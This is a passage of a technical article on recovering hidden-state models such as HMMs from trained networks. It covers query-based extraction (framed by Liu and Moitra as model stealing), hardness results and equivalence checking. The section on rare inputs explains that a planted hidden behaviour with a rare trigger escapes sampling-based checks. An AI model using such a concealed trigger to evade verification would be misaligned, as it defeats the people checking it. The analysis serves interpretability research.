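Randomly chosen histories and futures may miss an important direction in the matrix, so Kakade and colleagues' Algorithm 1 builds up a set of each as L* does, using histories as access words and futures as test words. It starts with one history and one future for each length, computes the matrices that fit them, and draws random strings from the distribution. If the matrices give the wrong probability for one of these strings followed by any test future, that string is a counterexample.

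The algorithm then finds the first position where the matrices go wrong. The symbols up to that point form a new basis history. The new test future is the next symbol followed by a test future already in use at the following position. Adding this pair always raises the rank of the small matrix of known probabilities by one, which can happen at most rT times, so the process must stop. If enough random strings produce no counterexample, the model is probably close to the true distribution.

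The noisy parity HMM shows why the choice of test futures matters. At each length before the label, its matrix has only two distinct columns, one for each value of the running parity, so two histories are enough for a basis. But any future that stops before the label has the same probability after both histories. A useful test must include every remaining bit and the label. The algorithm can build such tests one symbol at a time, working back from the end of the string.

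Kakade and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that this algorithm approximates any binary distribution of rank r to within total variation distance ε, with high probability, in time polynomial in r, T and 1/ε. The algorithm needs samples and exact conditional probabilities. Someone with a network's weights can supply both, apart from rounding error.

### Why approximate answers are harder to use

Even with exact queries, a trained network only approximates its source. Small random errors in the entries of a rank-2 matrix will almost always give it full rank, so an algorithm that treats every discrepancy as a counterexample could keep adding histories to account for the network's errors. A practical method has to tolerate small errors. It also needs this tolerance if each query returns a random continuation, because the learner then has to estimate probabilities from repeated trials.

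Kakade and colleagues' Theorem 2 covers this second kind of query. Most of the technical analysis deals with how errors grow when a program multiplies many estimated matrices. Estimating the matrices is also difficult, because the probabilities of long futures are tiny. In the parity HMM with 100 bits left before the label, every future has a probability of around 10^−30 or less, so the columns for even and odd parity are almost identical in absolute terms, even though each complete future is nine times as likely under one parity as under the other. To detect this difference, the algorithm divides each future's probability by its average over the basis histories.

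This does not help with every distribution, so the theorem includes a condition called fidelity. After the rescaling, with histories also weighted by how often they occur, the matrix's smallest non-zero singular value measures the weakest signal the learner has to detect. A distribution has fidelity Δ if, for every length, there is a basis of at most 1/Δ histories for which the square of this singular value is at least Δ. The running time is polynomial in 1/Δ, the rank, the length, the alphabet size and 1/ε.

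Kakade and colleagues prove that a parity HMM with noise rate α has fidelity at least (1 − 2α)²/2, regardless of the length of the string or the size of the secret set. This bound is 0.32 when α is 0.1 and 0.0002 when α is 0.49. They also prove that fidelity is adequate for the full-rank HMMs that Hsu and colleagues' spectral method can learn and for the HMMs that Sharan and colleagues handle with short blocks of symbols. The theorem therefore covers the standard hard example and the main classes of HMM that researchers could already learn from samples.

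Some HMMs have exponentially small fidelity. Kakade and colleagues had no evidence that these were hard to learn with conditional samples, but their proof could not control the build-up of errors. Ignoring the weak directions might solve this, but they did not know whether the remaining distribution would still have low rank. They left open whether an efficient algorithm could learn every low-rank distribution from conditional samples.

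A polynomial-time algorithm can also be very slow. In their proof, the bound on the samples needed to estimate one matrix entry grows with the tenth power of the basis size, the fourth power of the string length and the sixth power of 1/ε, where ε here means the error in that entry. For two basis histories, binary strings of length 100 and an error of 0.01, the formula gives about 4 × 10^23 samples, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. This is only an upper bound, and the parity attack shows that a method designed for one type of HMM can need far fewer.

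### An algorithm for every low-rank distribution

In *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, Liu and Moitra (2024) solved the open problem. They frame it as model stealing, in which an outsider tries to copy a proprietary model by querying it. Their algorithm uses only conditional samples and needs no fidelity condition. It learns any distribution of rank S to within a chosen error in total variation distance. The number of queries and the running time are polynomial in the rank, the alphabet size, the string length and the reciprocal of that error.

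The algorithm first estimates next-symbol probabilities from repeated queries. It does this once for each prefix and reuses the result whenever that prefix recurs. All of its estimates are therefore exact probabilities from a single distribution close to the true one, so different parts of the calculation are consistent.

The next step is to choose a basis that keeps the coefficients small. In the two-state example, the histories 01 and 10 lead to similar belief states. If they form the basis for histories of length two, the combination for 11 needs coefficients of about 3 and −2, which amplify errors in the basis columns. With 11 and 00 as the basis, every other history of length two has coefficients between 0 and 1. A set of vectors that can express all the others with bounded coefficients is called a barycentric spanner. Any finite collection of vectors contains a spanner with coefficients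 between −1 and 1. Liu and Moitra find an approximate spanner for most histories by sampling a polynomial number of histories and futures.

Even with a good basis, errors can build up as the learned model generates a string. After each symbol, the program has to express the new history in terms of the basis for the next length. A natural correction is to replace the result with the nearest valid combination that has small coefficients. But if "nearest" is measured in total variation distance, it can double the distance from the true distribution. An error of one in a million that doubled at each step would exceed 1 after 20 steps.

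Liu and Moitra instead choose the valid combination with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uncorrected result. The valid combinations form a convex set, so projecting the estimate onto it in this way never increases the divergence from any member of the set to the estimate. The true distribution is, up to a small error, a member of the set, so the correction cannot move the estimate further from the truth, and each step adds only a small error. Over 100 steps, errors of one in a million add up to one in ten thousand.

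The drawback is that the learned model must solve an optimisation problem for every symbol it generates. Liu and Moitra's theorem guarantees an efficient generator, which consists of a list of representative histories, some probabilities and a procedure for combining them. This is an explicit model in the sense that someone could run it without the original network, but it has no labelled hidden states.

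Their proof works with a distribution that is only close to a low-rank one, so the method should also work on a network whose next-symbol probabilities are very close to a low-rank model's after every prefix. Training doesn't guarantee this closeness, because a network with excellent average accuracy can still be wrong after rare prefixes, as in the parity attack with a single 1.

### When the rank is too large

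All these methods take time that grows with the rank, which can be very large even for a model with a short description. Suppose 50 independent copies of the two-state HMM emit their symbols in turn. A full description needs only the three small tables of the original HMM and the number 50. But the joint hidden state consists of the states of all 50 copies, so it has 2^50 possible values, or about 10^15. The rank is also 2^50, because the history-by-future matrix for the whole system combines one rank-2 matrix from each copy, and their ranks multiply.

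Someone who knew about the 50 copies could separate the symbols and learn each copy easily. The general algorithm does not search for this kind of structure, so it would need a basis of 2^50 histories and a matrix with about 10^30 entries.

This matters for language models, which plausibly track many things at once, such as the topic, the tense and whether a bracket is open. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, consider HMMs too simple to generate meaningful language. They find much more structure in the log-probabilities of modern language models than in the probabilities, which suggests a different notion of rank.

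### When queries do not help

Some functions are hard to learn even if the learner can choose every input. A pseudorandom function is an efficiently computable function with a secret key that no efficient observer can tell from a random function without the key. A sequence model could emit 100 random bits followed by the value of a pseudorandom function on those bits. A neural network of moderate size can reproduce this model's predictions exactly if its weights contain the key, because a network can simulate any Boolean circuit of similar size.

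Suppose an efficient learner could query this network on chosen strings and then predict the last symbol for a new random string noticeably better than chance. We could use it to test whether an unknown function was pseudorandom or truly random, by letting it query the function and checking its prediction on a new input. If the function were truly random, the earlier answers would contain no information about the new one, so the learner would be right only half the time. If the learner did noticeably better, we could tell that the function was pseudorandom, but by definition no efficient test can tell the two apart. Angluin and Kharitonov credit this argument to Valiant in *When Won't Membership Queries Help?*. Valiant used it to show that general Boolean circuits are unlearnable with membership queries if one-way functions exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to invert,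 and most of cryptography assumes they exist.

This is consistent with Liu and Moitra's theorem. If the sequence model's rank grew only polynomially with the number of bits, their algorithm would learn the model and break the pseudorandom function, so the rank must grow faster than any polynomial.

Angluin and Kharitonov extend the hardness to much simpler classes. Kearns and Valiant had treated an eavesdropper as a learner with samples. A learner with membership queries corresponds to a stronger attacker, who can have any ciphertext decrypted before trying to decrypt a new one. Some public-key ciphers resist even this attack, under the same assumptions as Kearns and Valiant's. If a class of functions can express the decryption rule of such a cipher, no efficient algorithm can learn that class with membership queries. Angluin and Kharitonov prove this for several classes, including Boolean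 formulas, context-free grammars, intersections of several DFAs, and threshold circuits of constant depth, which are neural networks with a fixed number of layers and units that output only 0 or 1.

Queries make a single DFA easy to learn, but not an intersection of several, because of how the hardness proofs encode a problem as strings. The encoding for a single DFA repeats the same input many times in a row. A learner with queries can submit strings whose copies differ, which never appear in the data, and the responses can expose the automaton's structure. An intersection of small DFAs can check that all the copies agree and reject every other string, so a learner gains nothing from these queries. A single DFA would have to be far too large to make the same check. Queries on malformed inputs can therefore help a learner, but a model can also be built to make them useless.

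Nondeterministic finite automata (NFAs) are also on the list, which is consistent with the results for HMMs because the queries return different information. An NFA can have several possible moves for the same symbol, and it accepts a string if at least one path ends in an accepting state. Choosing among the moves at random turns it into a probabilistic machine with the same number of states, which Liu and Moitra's algorithm can learn. The probability that a random path accepts is a sum over paths, and this keeps the rank low. A membership query returns only whether that sum is greater than zero. If a string has one accepting path in 2^100, a learned distribution can be extremely close to the true one and still be wrong about whether the NFA accepts the string. The positive results are therefore more relevant to a network that outputs probabilities, provided the rank is small.

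Angluin and Kharitonov's learner has to make predictions about ciphertexts, which are unnatural inputs. Kharitonov's *Cryptographic Hardness of Distribution-specific Learning* proves hardness for a natural choice of test inputs, uniformly random strings. Even with membership queries, predicting Boolean formulas and constant-depth threshold circuits slightly better than chance on these inputs is hard. The proof assumes that factoring is hard for products of two primes that each leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. It uses a generator that repeatedly squares a number modulo such a product and outputs the last bit each time. The function to be learned takes a position in this sequence and returns the bit there. These functions are still specially designed, however, and for any given polynomial-time learner, only a small fraction of them are provably hard.

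These proofs treat the network as a black box. In the pseudorandom example, the key is somewhere in the weights, and a procedure that reads the weights might find it. The proofs therefore rule out general methods that only query the network, but leave open whether extraction from the weights is hard.

### The network's distribution and its source's

Querying a network returns the network's probabilities, which may differ from those of the process that produced its training data. If the network is within a total variation distance of 0.05 of that process, and the extracted model is within 0.01 of the network, then the extracted model is within 0.06 of the process. If the network approximates the process poorly, even an accurate extraction doesn't guarantee that the extracted model is close to the process.

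This limits what the parity attack can achieve. If LPN is hard, efficient training on samples alone will not produce a network that predicts the labels of a typical parity HMM with 1,000 bits. It might produce one that gives both labels a probability of 0.5 after every string. This network has rank 1, and a learner could quickly extract a perfect model of it, but the model would describe fair coin flips and contain no information about the secret set. Queries remove the hardness only if the network already contains the structure, either because the source was easy to learn or because the network's designer put the secret into the weights.

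## Does a perfect predictor reveal the hidden states behind it?

Even when extraction by queries recovers the exact probability of every string, the numbers inside the extracted model need not be probabilities of hidden states. To get hidden states, we still have to find an HMM that gives the same string probabilities. There may be several such HMMs, the smallest may be hard to compute, and for some distributions no finite HMM exists.

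### Many models for one distribution

An HMM of a fair coin needs only one hidden state, which emits 1 or 0 with equal probability. An HMM with two states can produce the same distribution over sequences. One state always emits 1, the other always emits 0, and the next state is equally likely to be either. Each flip then reveals the hidden state, but the state has no effect on later flips. Both models fit the distribution equally well, so the only reason to prefer the first is that it has fewer states.

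Removing surplus states does not always leave a single model. Jaeger (2000), in *Observable operator models for discrete stochastic time series*, proved that two observable operator models of the smallest possible dimension give the same distribution exactly when a change of basis connects them. This means that some invertible matrix R, whose columns each sum to 1, turns the first model into the second by replacing its starting vector w with Rw and each symbol matrix A with RAR⁻¹. In the product of the new matrices along a string, each R⁻¹ cancels the R next to it. Because the columns of the remaining R sum to 1, the entries of the final vector still add up to the same probability for the string.

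The two-state example from earlier sections shows this. Its own matrix for the symbol 1 was A₁ = [0.72 0.02; 0.08 0.18], and the matrix we found by queries was B₁ = [0.772 0.228; −0.128 0.128]. The change of basis between them has

R⁻¹ = [0.74 0.26; 0.26 0.74],

whose columns are the belief states after the histories 1 and 0. To get from B₁ back to hidden states, we need a change of basis that removes the negative entries from the matrices for both symbols.

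Many changes of basis do this. One of them gives a two-state probabilistic automaton whose states emit 1 with probabilities 0.74 and 0.26, where the original has 0.8 and 0.2. The first probability can take any value between about 0.723 and 0.823, with the second equal to one minus the first, and the output distribution stays exactly the same. In all of these automata except the original, the next state depends on the symbol just emitted as well as on the current state. In an HMM it depends only on the current state, so the original is the only two-state HMM among them, up to the order of its states.

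### Non-negative factors

An HMM weights each hidden state's predictions by a probability, so if it has n states, its table of future probabilities is the product of two tables that have no negative entries and share a dimension of n. The smallest such n is the table's non-negative rank. Ordinary rank allows negative entries, so it can be smaller. Kakade and colleagues note that the non-negative rank can be exponentially larger.

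In a small example with four letters, each letter is followed by one of two letters with equal probability: a by a or b, b by a or c, c by b or d, and d by c or d. Averaging the predictions after a and d gives every letter a probability of one quarter, and so does averaging those after b and c. The four sets of predictions are therefore linearly dependent, and the rank is 3.

But three hidden states are not enough. The pairs ab, ba, cd and dc can all occur. If one hidden state could account for both ab and ba, it could follow b and also emit b, so bb would sometimes occur, which it never does. The same argument works for any two of the four pairs, so each pair needs its own hidden state.

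*On the complexity of nonnegative matrix factorization* (Vavasis, 2007) turns the search for non-negative factors into a geometry problem. For a table of rank 3, each history is a point in a plane. The points at which no future has a negative probability form a region around the histories. Three hidden states work if they are the corners of a triangle that contains every history and stays inside the region. In the four-letter example, the region is a square with a history at each corner, so no triangle inside it can contain every history.

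Vavasis also considered a square with four histories in different places. Two are at the midpoints of the left and right sides, and two are on the vertical centre line, a quarter and three quarters of the way up. Exactly two triangles fit. One has the left side as an edge and its third corner at the midpoint of the right side, and the other is its mirror image. The two triangles correspond to three-state models that make identical predictions but share no hidden state.

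This choice between two triangles can represent a true-or-false variable. Vavasis combined one such choice per variable into a single shape, with 3p + q dimensions for a formula with p variables and q clauses. The higher-dimensional version of a triangle fits inside this shape only if some assignment satisfies the formula. Deciding whether a table's non-negative rank equals its rank is therefore NP-hard, and so is computing the non-negative rank.

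The problem is easier for small ranks. A table of rank 2 always has non-negative factors with a shared dimension of 2, and they are easy to find. *Introduction to Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2017) describes an algorithm that, for any fixed rank r, runs in time polynomial in the size of the table, but the exponent is r², which is 2,500 for 50 hidden states. According to the survey, even checking whether a 4-by-4 table has non-negative rank 3 seemed impractical with the solvers of the time, although heuristics without guarantees could factorise tables with a few dozen rows and columns.

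The exact answer may also require irrational numbers. *The nonnegative rank of a matrix* (2016) gives a 21-by-21 table of whole numbers that is a sum of 19 non-negative tables of rank 1, but only if some of their entries are irrational. Rounded values would be good enough for extraction, but finding an approximate answer can also be hard. According to its title, *Strong NP-Hardness of Rank-2 Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2026) proves hardness even for two factors. The exact problem is easy at rank 2, so this result must concern tables that two factors can only approximate, as with the output of a trained network.

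### The probability clock

In the four-letter example, requiring probabilities to be nonnegative adds one state. Jaeger's "probability clock" has rank 3, but no HMM with finitely many states can reproduce it.

The clock emits two symbols, a and b, and stores three numbers that start at (0.75, 0, 0.25). Each a halves all three numbers and rotates the last two, treated as a point in a plane, by 1 radian (about 57 degrees). Each b resets the numbers to their starting values. After t consecutive a's, the three numbers are proportional to (0.75, 0.25 sin t, 0.25 cos t), and the probability of another a rises and falls as t grows.

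| Copies of a since the last b | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the next symbol is a | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.60 |

A full turn takes 2π steps, or about 6.28, so the pattern never repeats exactly. In an equivalent HMM, the hidden states would be the corners of a polygon, and the rotation for symbol a would have to keep the polygon inside itself. Rotation preserves area, so the polygon would have to land exactly on itself, with each corner moving to a corner. With finitely many corners, some number of rotations would return every corner to its starting point. No number of 1-radian rotations does this, because 1 radian is not a rational fraction of a full turn.

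If the angle is a rational fraction of a full turn, an HMM can exist, but Jaeger shows that it needs at least as many states as there are steps before the rotation repeats. For a rotation of one thousandth of a turn, the HMM needs at least 1,000 hidden states, even though the operator model has only three dimensions.

This result concerns exact equality. The chance of 20 copies of a in a row after a reset is about one in a million. A 20-state automaton that counts the copies of a since the last b, up to 19, is therefore within a total variation distance of 0.0001 of the clock on strings of 100 symbols. The clock is proof that a small operator model need not have a small HMM behind it, but it does not rule out a useful approximation.

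We also cannot tell whether a learned operator model will give some string a negative probability, as *Expressiveness and Learning of Hidden Quantum Markov Models* (2019) points out. In Jaeger's own example, this problem went unnoticed for years. *An improved probability clock* (Jaeger, 2012) reports that his original starting point gives negative probabilities for some angles other than 1 radian. At 3 radians, for instance, the formula works for the first eleven copies of a, but after the twelfth it gives b a probability of about −0.12. Starting at (0.9, 0, 0.1) fixes this for every angle.

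### Most hidden Markov models are easy to recover

These difficulties come from specially built examples. Huang, Ge and colleagues proved in *Minimal Realization Problems for Hidden Markov Models* (2014) that, for almost all HMMs, an efficient algorithm can recover the smallest HMM from the exact probabilities of short strings. This takes about as much computation as finding the smallest operator model.

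Their method works by splitting each string into a past, a present symbol and a future. These three parts are independent given the hidden state in the middle, so their joint probabilities form a three-way table that is a sum of one simple term per hidden state. A two-way table usually has many factorisations, but under mild conditions a three-way table has only one, apart from the order and scale of its terms. The true factors contain no negative numbers, so the algorithm finds non-negative factors without searching for them.

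We can do this by hand for the two-state example. Let P₁ be the table of probabilities for the first and third symbols when the second is 1, and P₀ the same table when the second is 0. Then

P₁P₀⁻¹ = [4.528 −1.503; 1.503 −0.278].

The eigenvalues of this matrix, 4 and 0.25, are the odds that each hidden state emits 1, so the emission probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. The eigenvector for 4, scaled to sum to 1, gives the probabilities of the next symbol when the current state is A, which are (0.74, 0.26). Given the emission probabilities, the model must stay in A with probability 0.9 to produce these values. The frequencies of three-symbol strings therefore determine the whole HMM, except for the names of the two states.

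For k hidden states and d symbols, the theorem requires pasts and futures whose length grows only as log_d k. In tests with up to almost 3,000 states, a length of log_d k, rounded up, was enough. With 1,000 states and two symbols, that length is ten, which gives 1,024 possible pasts and 1,024 possible futures.

"Almost all" here means that if we fill an HMM's tables with random numbers, the probability that the method fails is zero. The exceptions include the noisy parity HMM, which needs strings about as long as the whole parity problem, and every HMM whose transition table is singular. Huang and colleagues give a second algorithm that works for many HMMs with singular transition tables, provided they have at least as many symbols as states.

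Random tables are a poor guide to models with a designed structure. A model designed to count, follow a grammar or keep two variables separate has exact zeros and repeated entries in its tables, which random tables almost never have. Some of these models are still easy to recover, but the theorem does not guarantee it for any particular one.

Models close to an exception also cause problems. Huang and colleagues' bound on the number of samples needed for the operator model grows with 1/σ⁸, where σ, the smallest singular value the method relies on, can be arbitrarily small. If σ is 0.01, this factor alone is 10¹⁶. Reading the probabilities from a network avoids sampling, but a small σ also magnifies the network's errors.

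### Predicting can take more states than generating

Recovering the HMM gives us its hidden states, but not a list of the states that a predictor has to distinguish. If the two-state example emits only 1s, the probability of state A rises with each 1, from 0.5 to 0.740, 0.835, 0.862, 0.869 and so on, toward a limit of about 0.872 that it never reaches. Each of these belief states gives a different prediction for the next symbol.

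A machine with two states can therefore generate the sequence, but an exact predictor needs infinitely many states if its current state and the latest symbol determine its next state. A neural network can store the belief state as a continuously varying number, so researchers looking for belief states inside networks search for a geometric arrangement of points rather than a short list. In this example, a finite list can still approximate the exact predictor closely, because each 1 shrinks the belief state's distance from its limit to about a quarter of its previous value.

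The same figures mean that we can never be more than 87.2 per cent sure which hidden state will emit the next symbol, however many symbols we have seen.

### When inference is hard

Updating an HMM's belief state takes little computation, but other probabilistic models can be much shorter to write down and take far more computation to use. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables in which arrows run from causes to effects, and each variable has a table of probabilities that depends on its direct causes. An HMM is a simple case in which the hidden states form a chain.

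Cooper proved in 1990 that computing probabilities in a Bayesian network is NP-hard. The reason is that a network can encode a logical formula. Each variable in the formula becomes a fair coin flip, each clause becomes a variable that is true if the flips satisfy it, and a final variable is true if every clause is. The final variable has a probability above zero only if some assignment satisfies the formula. Dagum and Luby proved in 1993 that even estimating a conditional probability to within any fixed error below one half is NP-hard.

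This limits which models a neural network can match, because a network of fixed size does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each symbol. If neural networks could match the conditional probabilities of every Bayesian network while growing only polynomially with the Bayesian network's size, small circuits could solve NP-hard problems, which most complexity theorists think is impossible. A neural network of moderate size can therefore predict perfectly only where inference is tractable. If its training data came from a model with hard inference, it has to use shortcuts that are sometimes wrong, and a faithful extraction would recover those shortcuts.

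### The missing labels

Even if none of these obstacles applied and we recovered the right hidden variables, they would have names like state 17 and state 18, and we would still not know what they represent. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that this is the central problem of interpretability and that explicit probabilistic models share it with neural networks. His *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022) starts from a textbook diagram in which the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of which can make the pavement wet, and wet pavement is slippery.

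Wentworth points out that the mathematics does not use the words that make the diagram look easy to understand. The same diagram could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work. If the labels were random strings, a reader would have to discover what each variable stands for, just as a researcher has to discover whether a particular neuron responds to trees. A label can also mislead, because a reader who sees "sprinkler" may assume that the variable tracks the sprinkler when it does not.

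Commenters mostly accept this point but dispute the title. One argues that a probabilistic model with 5 unlabelled numbers is plainly easier to interpret than a neural network that needs 5,000 for the same task, but that neither is easy to interpret if the counts are a trillion and a quadrillion. The commenter thinks a probabilistic model with human-level abilities would have billions of unlabelled parts, and suggests the title should say that such systems can be "giant inscrutable messes too".

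Another reply is that researchers would make a great deal of progress by finding that a neural network runs a known inference algorithm on some large Bayesian network, even if they could not name the variables. They would know which parts store information about the world and which parts reason with it, as someone who builds a Bayesian network directly does from the start. This seems to be the best case for extraction without labels, since the weights mix stored information and reasoning together.

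A commenter who works on probabilistic programming gives examples of large models that people understand, including the Unity game engine and the epidemic simulator GLEAMviz. But people wrote those models and chose their variables. Another participant says that learning a model, whatever its form, leaves its variables unlabelled. An extracted model gets its variables from a trained network, so they are unlabelled too.

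In a small HMM, we can guess a name for each hidden state from the strings that tend to come before and after it. This is feasible for fifty states but not for a billion. The names may also not be unique. In Vavasis's square, two sets of three states explain the same predictions, and a name that suits a state in one set may not suit any state in the other.

Jaeger describes how to avoid guessing by choosing a basis in which every coordinate is the probability of some visible future event. In the two-state example, the coordinates can be the probabilities that the next symbol is 1 and that it is 0, and the matrix for the symbol 1 becomes [0.772 −0.128; 0.228 0.128]. Multiplying the starting vector (0.5, 0.5) by it gives (0.322, 0.178), the probabilities of the strings 11 and 10. The coordinates have clear meanings, but they don't describe what causes the events. The events can also be obscure.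 In the noisy parity HMM, the natural event is that the label will match the parity of the secret bits still to come, which nobody can describe without knowing the secret set.

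## Can one check that an extracted model matches the network?

Suppose an extraction procedure returns an HMM, and we want to know whether it matches the network. A match could mean exactly the same probability on every string, close agreement on typical strings, or close agreement on every string. No algorithm can check exact agreement in general. We can measure agreement on typical strings with little computation by sampling. The difficulty of checking close agreement on every string depends on how we measure the difference.

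### Exact agreement

In *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) prove that it is undecidable whether a recurrent network and a given probabilistic automaton assign the same probability to every string. This means that no algorithm answers the question correctly in every case, however long it runs. The networks they study keep a list of numbers called the hidden state. After each symbol, the network multiplies this list by a matrix of weights, adds numbers that depend on the symbol, and applies an activation function. The main results use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0.

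The proof relies on Turing machines, which are idealised computers with unlimited memory. No algorithm can decide, for every Turing machine, whether it eventually halts. Siegelmann and Sontag showed in 1995 that a recurrent network can simulate any Turing machine, because a single number of unlimited precision can store a string of bits of any length. For example, the bits 1, 0, 1 are stored as 1/4 + 0/16 + 1/64 = 0.265625. To put a new bit in front, the network divides the number by 4 and adds a quarter of the bit. Two such numbers can hold the machine's tape, one for each side of the current position, while other hidden units keep track of the program.

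Marzouk and de la Higuera build a network that simulates a machine and whose only outputs are the symbol a and an end marker. One hidden unit stays at 0 while the machine runs and changes to 1 when it halts. Until then, the network gives a and the end marker a probability of 1/2 each. When the machine halts, the probability of a becomes 2/3. A one-state automaton that always continues with probability 1/2 therefore exactly matches the network if and only if the machine never halts. An algorithm that could always check for a match would solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists. Nor can any algorithm compute the distance between every such network and automaton, since the distance is zero only when they match.

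Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2017), in *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers*, had already used the same simulation to prove results about networks alone. No algorithm can decide in general whether two recurrent networks are equivalent, or whether a network with fewer hidden units could make the same predictions. Nor can any algorithm decide in general whether a network is consistent, meaning that its probabilities for all finite strings add up to 1. A network can be inconsistent if it might never produce an end marker, and in one of their examples the finite strings have less than 15 per cent of the total probability. For two deterministic weighted automata, by contrast, an algorithm can test equivalence in time that grows with the cube of the total number of states.

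Exact agreement is much stricter than extraction requires. If the simulated machine halts after 100 steps, the network and the automaton agree until then, and fewer than one string in 10^30 is long enough to reach that point. The total variation distance between the network and the automaton is too small to matter, but an exact test would still have to detect the difference.

### Finite precision and limited context

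Real networks store each number in a fixed number of bits. The simulation uses two bits of precision for each bit of memory, so a 16-bit number could hold only about eight bits of memory. A recurrent network with finite precision has finitely many possible hidden states, so it is a finite automaton, and an algorithm can decide whether it matches another one. But 100 hidden units of 16 bits each have up to 2^1600 possible states, so listing them all is impractical.

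Limiting the length of the strings also makes the problem decidable. Marzouk and de la Higuera prove that checking agreement on all strings of at most m symbols is EXP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable in exponential time. This rules out a polynomial-time algorithm without relying on an unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP.

However, the hardness comes from writing the length limit m in binary. Twenty binary digits are enough for a limit of about a million symbols, and each extra digit doubles the number of steps that the network may simulate. With a limit of 1,000, there are only 1,001 strings of a's to check, and a single run of the network covers them all. The proof also needs numbers of unlimited precision, so it does not apply to a network with a fixed context window and 16-bit numbers.

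For a language model, the problem is instead the number of possible strings. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context of 1,000 tokens allow about 10^4699 full-length strings. An exhaustive check is possible in principle, but a useful method would need to avoid it.

### The largest difference on any string

Marzouk and de la Higuera also study consistent networks with any computable activation function. They measure the Chebyshev distance, the largest difference between the probabilities the two models give any single string. An algorithm can decide whether this distance exceeds a threshold c. It lists strings until their total probability exceeds 1 − c under both models. Every remaining string then has a probability below c under each model, so the models cannot differ by more than c on any of them. This could still take an extremely long time, because Chen and colleagues prove that no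 computable function of a consistent network's size bounds the length of its most probable string.

If we consider only strings up to a given length, the problem is NP-hard. The proof starts from a logical formula with n true-or-false variables and k clauses of three variables each. The automaton reads n bits as an assignment to the variables, picks a clause at random and checks whether the bits satisfy it. After the last bit, it stops with probability 0.8 if they do and 0.2 if they don't. At every step, the network gives 0 and 1 a probability of 0.4 each and stops with probability 0.2. An assignment that satisfies every clause is four times as likely under the automaton as under the network, which is the largest possible ratio. Finding out whether any string reaches this ratio therefore tells us whether the formula has a solution.

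This result does hold for finite-precision networks and more elaborate recurrent designs, as Marzouk and de la Higuera point out, because the network in the proof ignores its input and needs only a few bits per weight. It also applies to transformers, since they can output the same three probabilities after every string. The hardness comes from the automaton, whose hidden state records which clause it picked, and would remain even if we understood the network completely.

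But the result is a poor guide to whether we can detect a bad extraction. A random assignment satisfies seven eighths of the clauses on average, so a typical string of n bits is about 3.6 times as likely under the automaton as under the network. It is therefore easy to see that the two models disagree, even though it is hard to find out whether the ratio reaches 4 on some string.

The threshold is also tiny. With 100 variables, the largest possible difference in probability is about 10^−40. For a threshold such as 0.001, there is a fast method. If two models differ by more than 0.001 on a string, at least one of them gives that string, and each of its prefixes, a probability above 0.001. Under one model, fewer than 1,000 prefixes of any given length can be that probable. We can therefore build up all the relevant prefixes one symbol at a time, and for strings of up to 100 symbols there are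 fewer than 200,000 across both models.

A small Chebyshev distance does not guarantee a good match either. The noisy parity HMM has a total variation distance of 0.4 from fair coin flips. But when strings consist of 100 random bits and a label, both models assign every string a probability below 10^−30, so their Chebyshev distance is also below 10^−30.

Chen and colleagues show that hardness can also come from the network. Finding the most probable string of polynomial length in a consistent recurrent network is NP-complete, and unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can get arbitrarily close to the best probability. They find this surprising because a recurrent network has only one path for each string, while for probabilistic automata the problem is hard only when several paths can produce the same string and their probabilities add up.

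### Measuring the average error

We can estimate total variation distance from samples if the extracted model can compute the probability of a string, as an HMM can. Let P(x) be the network's probability for a string x and Q(x) the extracted model's. The total variation distance is the average of

max(0, 1 − Q(x)/P(x))

over strings x drawn from the network. In the two-state example, the strings 11 and 00 have probability 0.322 each, against 0.25 for a fair coin, so each of them contributes 1 − 0.25/0.322 ≈ 0.224. The other two strings contribute nothing. The network produces 11 or 00 with probability 0.644, which gives an average of 0.144, the distance we calculated directly in the first section.

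Each term lies between 0 and 1, so by a standard bound the number of samples needed for an error of ε is proportional to 1/ε². For an error of at most 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence, about 18,400 samples are enough. An error of 0.001 takes a hundred times as many. The number of samples does not depend on the length of the strings, the size of the network or the number of hidden states, although longer strings and larger networks make each sample slower to produce.

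Researchers who extract automata from networks already rely on sampling. As Marzouk and de la Higuera describe, Weiss and colleagues adapted Angluin's L* algorithm to recurrent networks. Weiss and colleagues later used samples from both models to decide whether a proposed probabilistic automaton was good enough, and proved that their method converges under a relaxed definition of equivalence. Okudono and colleagues used regression for the same step but gave no theoretical guarantee.

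### Rare inputs

The average can be small even if the two models disagree badly after some prefix. Suppose a network reads 100 random bits and then predicts a label, and its weights encode a logical formula. The network gives the label 1 a probability of 0.9 if the bits satisfy the formula and 0.5 otherwise. The extracted model always gives 0.5. Finding a prefix on which the two disagree requires finding a solution to the formula, which is NP-hard in general.

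This example needs neither unlimited precision nor long strings, and the next-symbol probabilities differ by 0.4. If only one of the 2^100 assignments satisfies the formula, the extracted model and the network will almost certainly agree on all 18,400 samples. The estimate would also be right, because the total variation distance is below 10^−30.

A sample of this size is also likely to miss much less extreme cases. If the models disagree on one input in a million, 18,400 samples have a 98 per cent chance of missing the disagreement. We would need about three million samples for a 95 per cent chance of finding one. A system that handles a billion inputs would receive about a thousand inputs on which the models disagree, and possibly more if its users' inputs differ from the ones we sampled. Someone who plants a hidden behaviour can make its trigger far rarer.

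### Finding the part of the network responsible

With access to the weights, we can also look for the part of a network that produces a behaviour, which interpretability researchers call a circuit. If a small circuit makes the same predictions as the whole network, we can study the circuit instead.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, study this search in multilayer perceptrons, networks that pass numbers forward through successive layers of neurons. Perceptrons are also a component of transformers. Their basic query asks for a sufficient circuit, a set of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the full network when it runs alone. A local version requires agreement on known inputs, and a global version requires it on every possible input. Other queries ask:

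- which neurons belong to every minimal sufficient circuit
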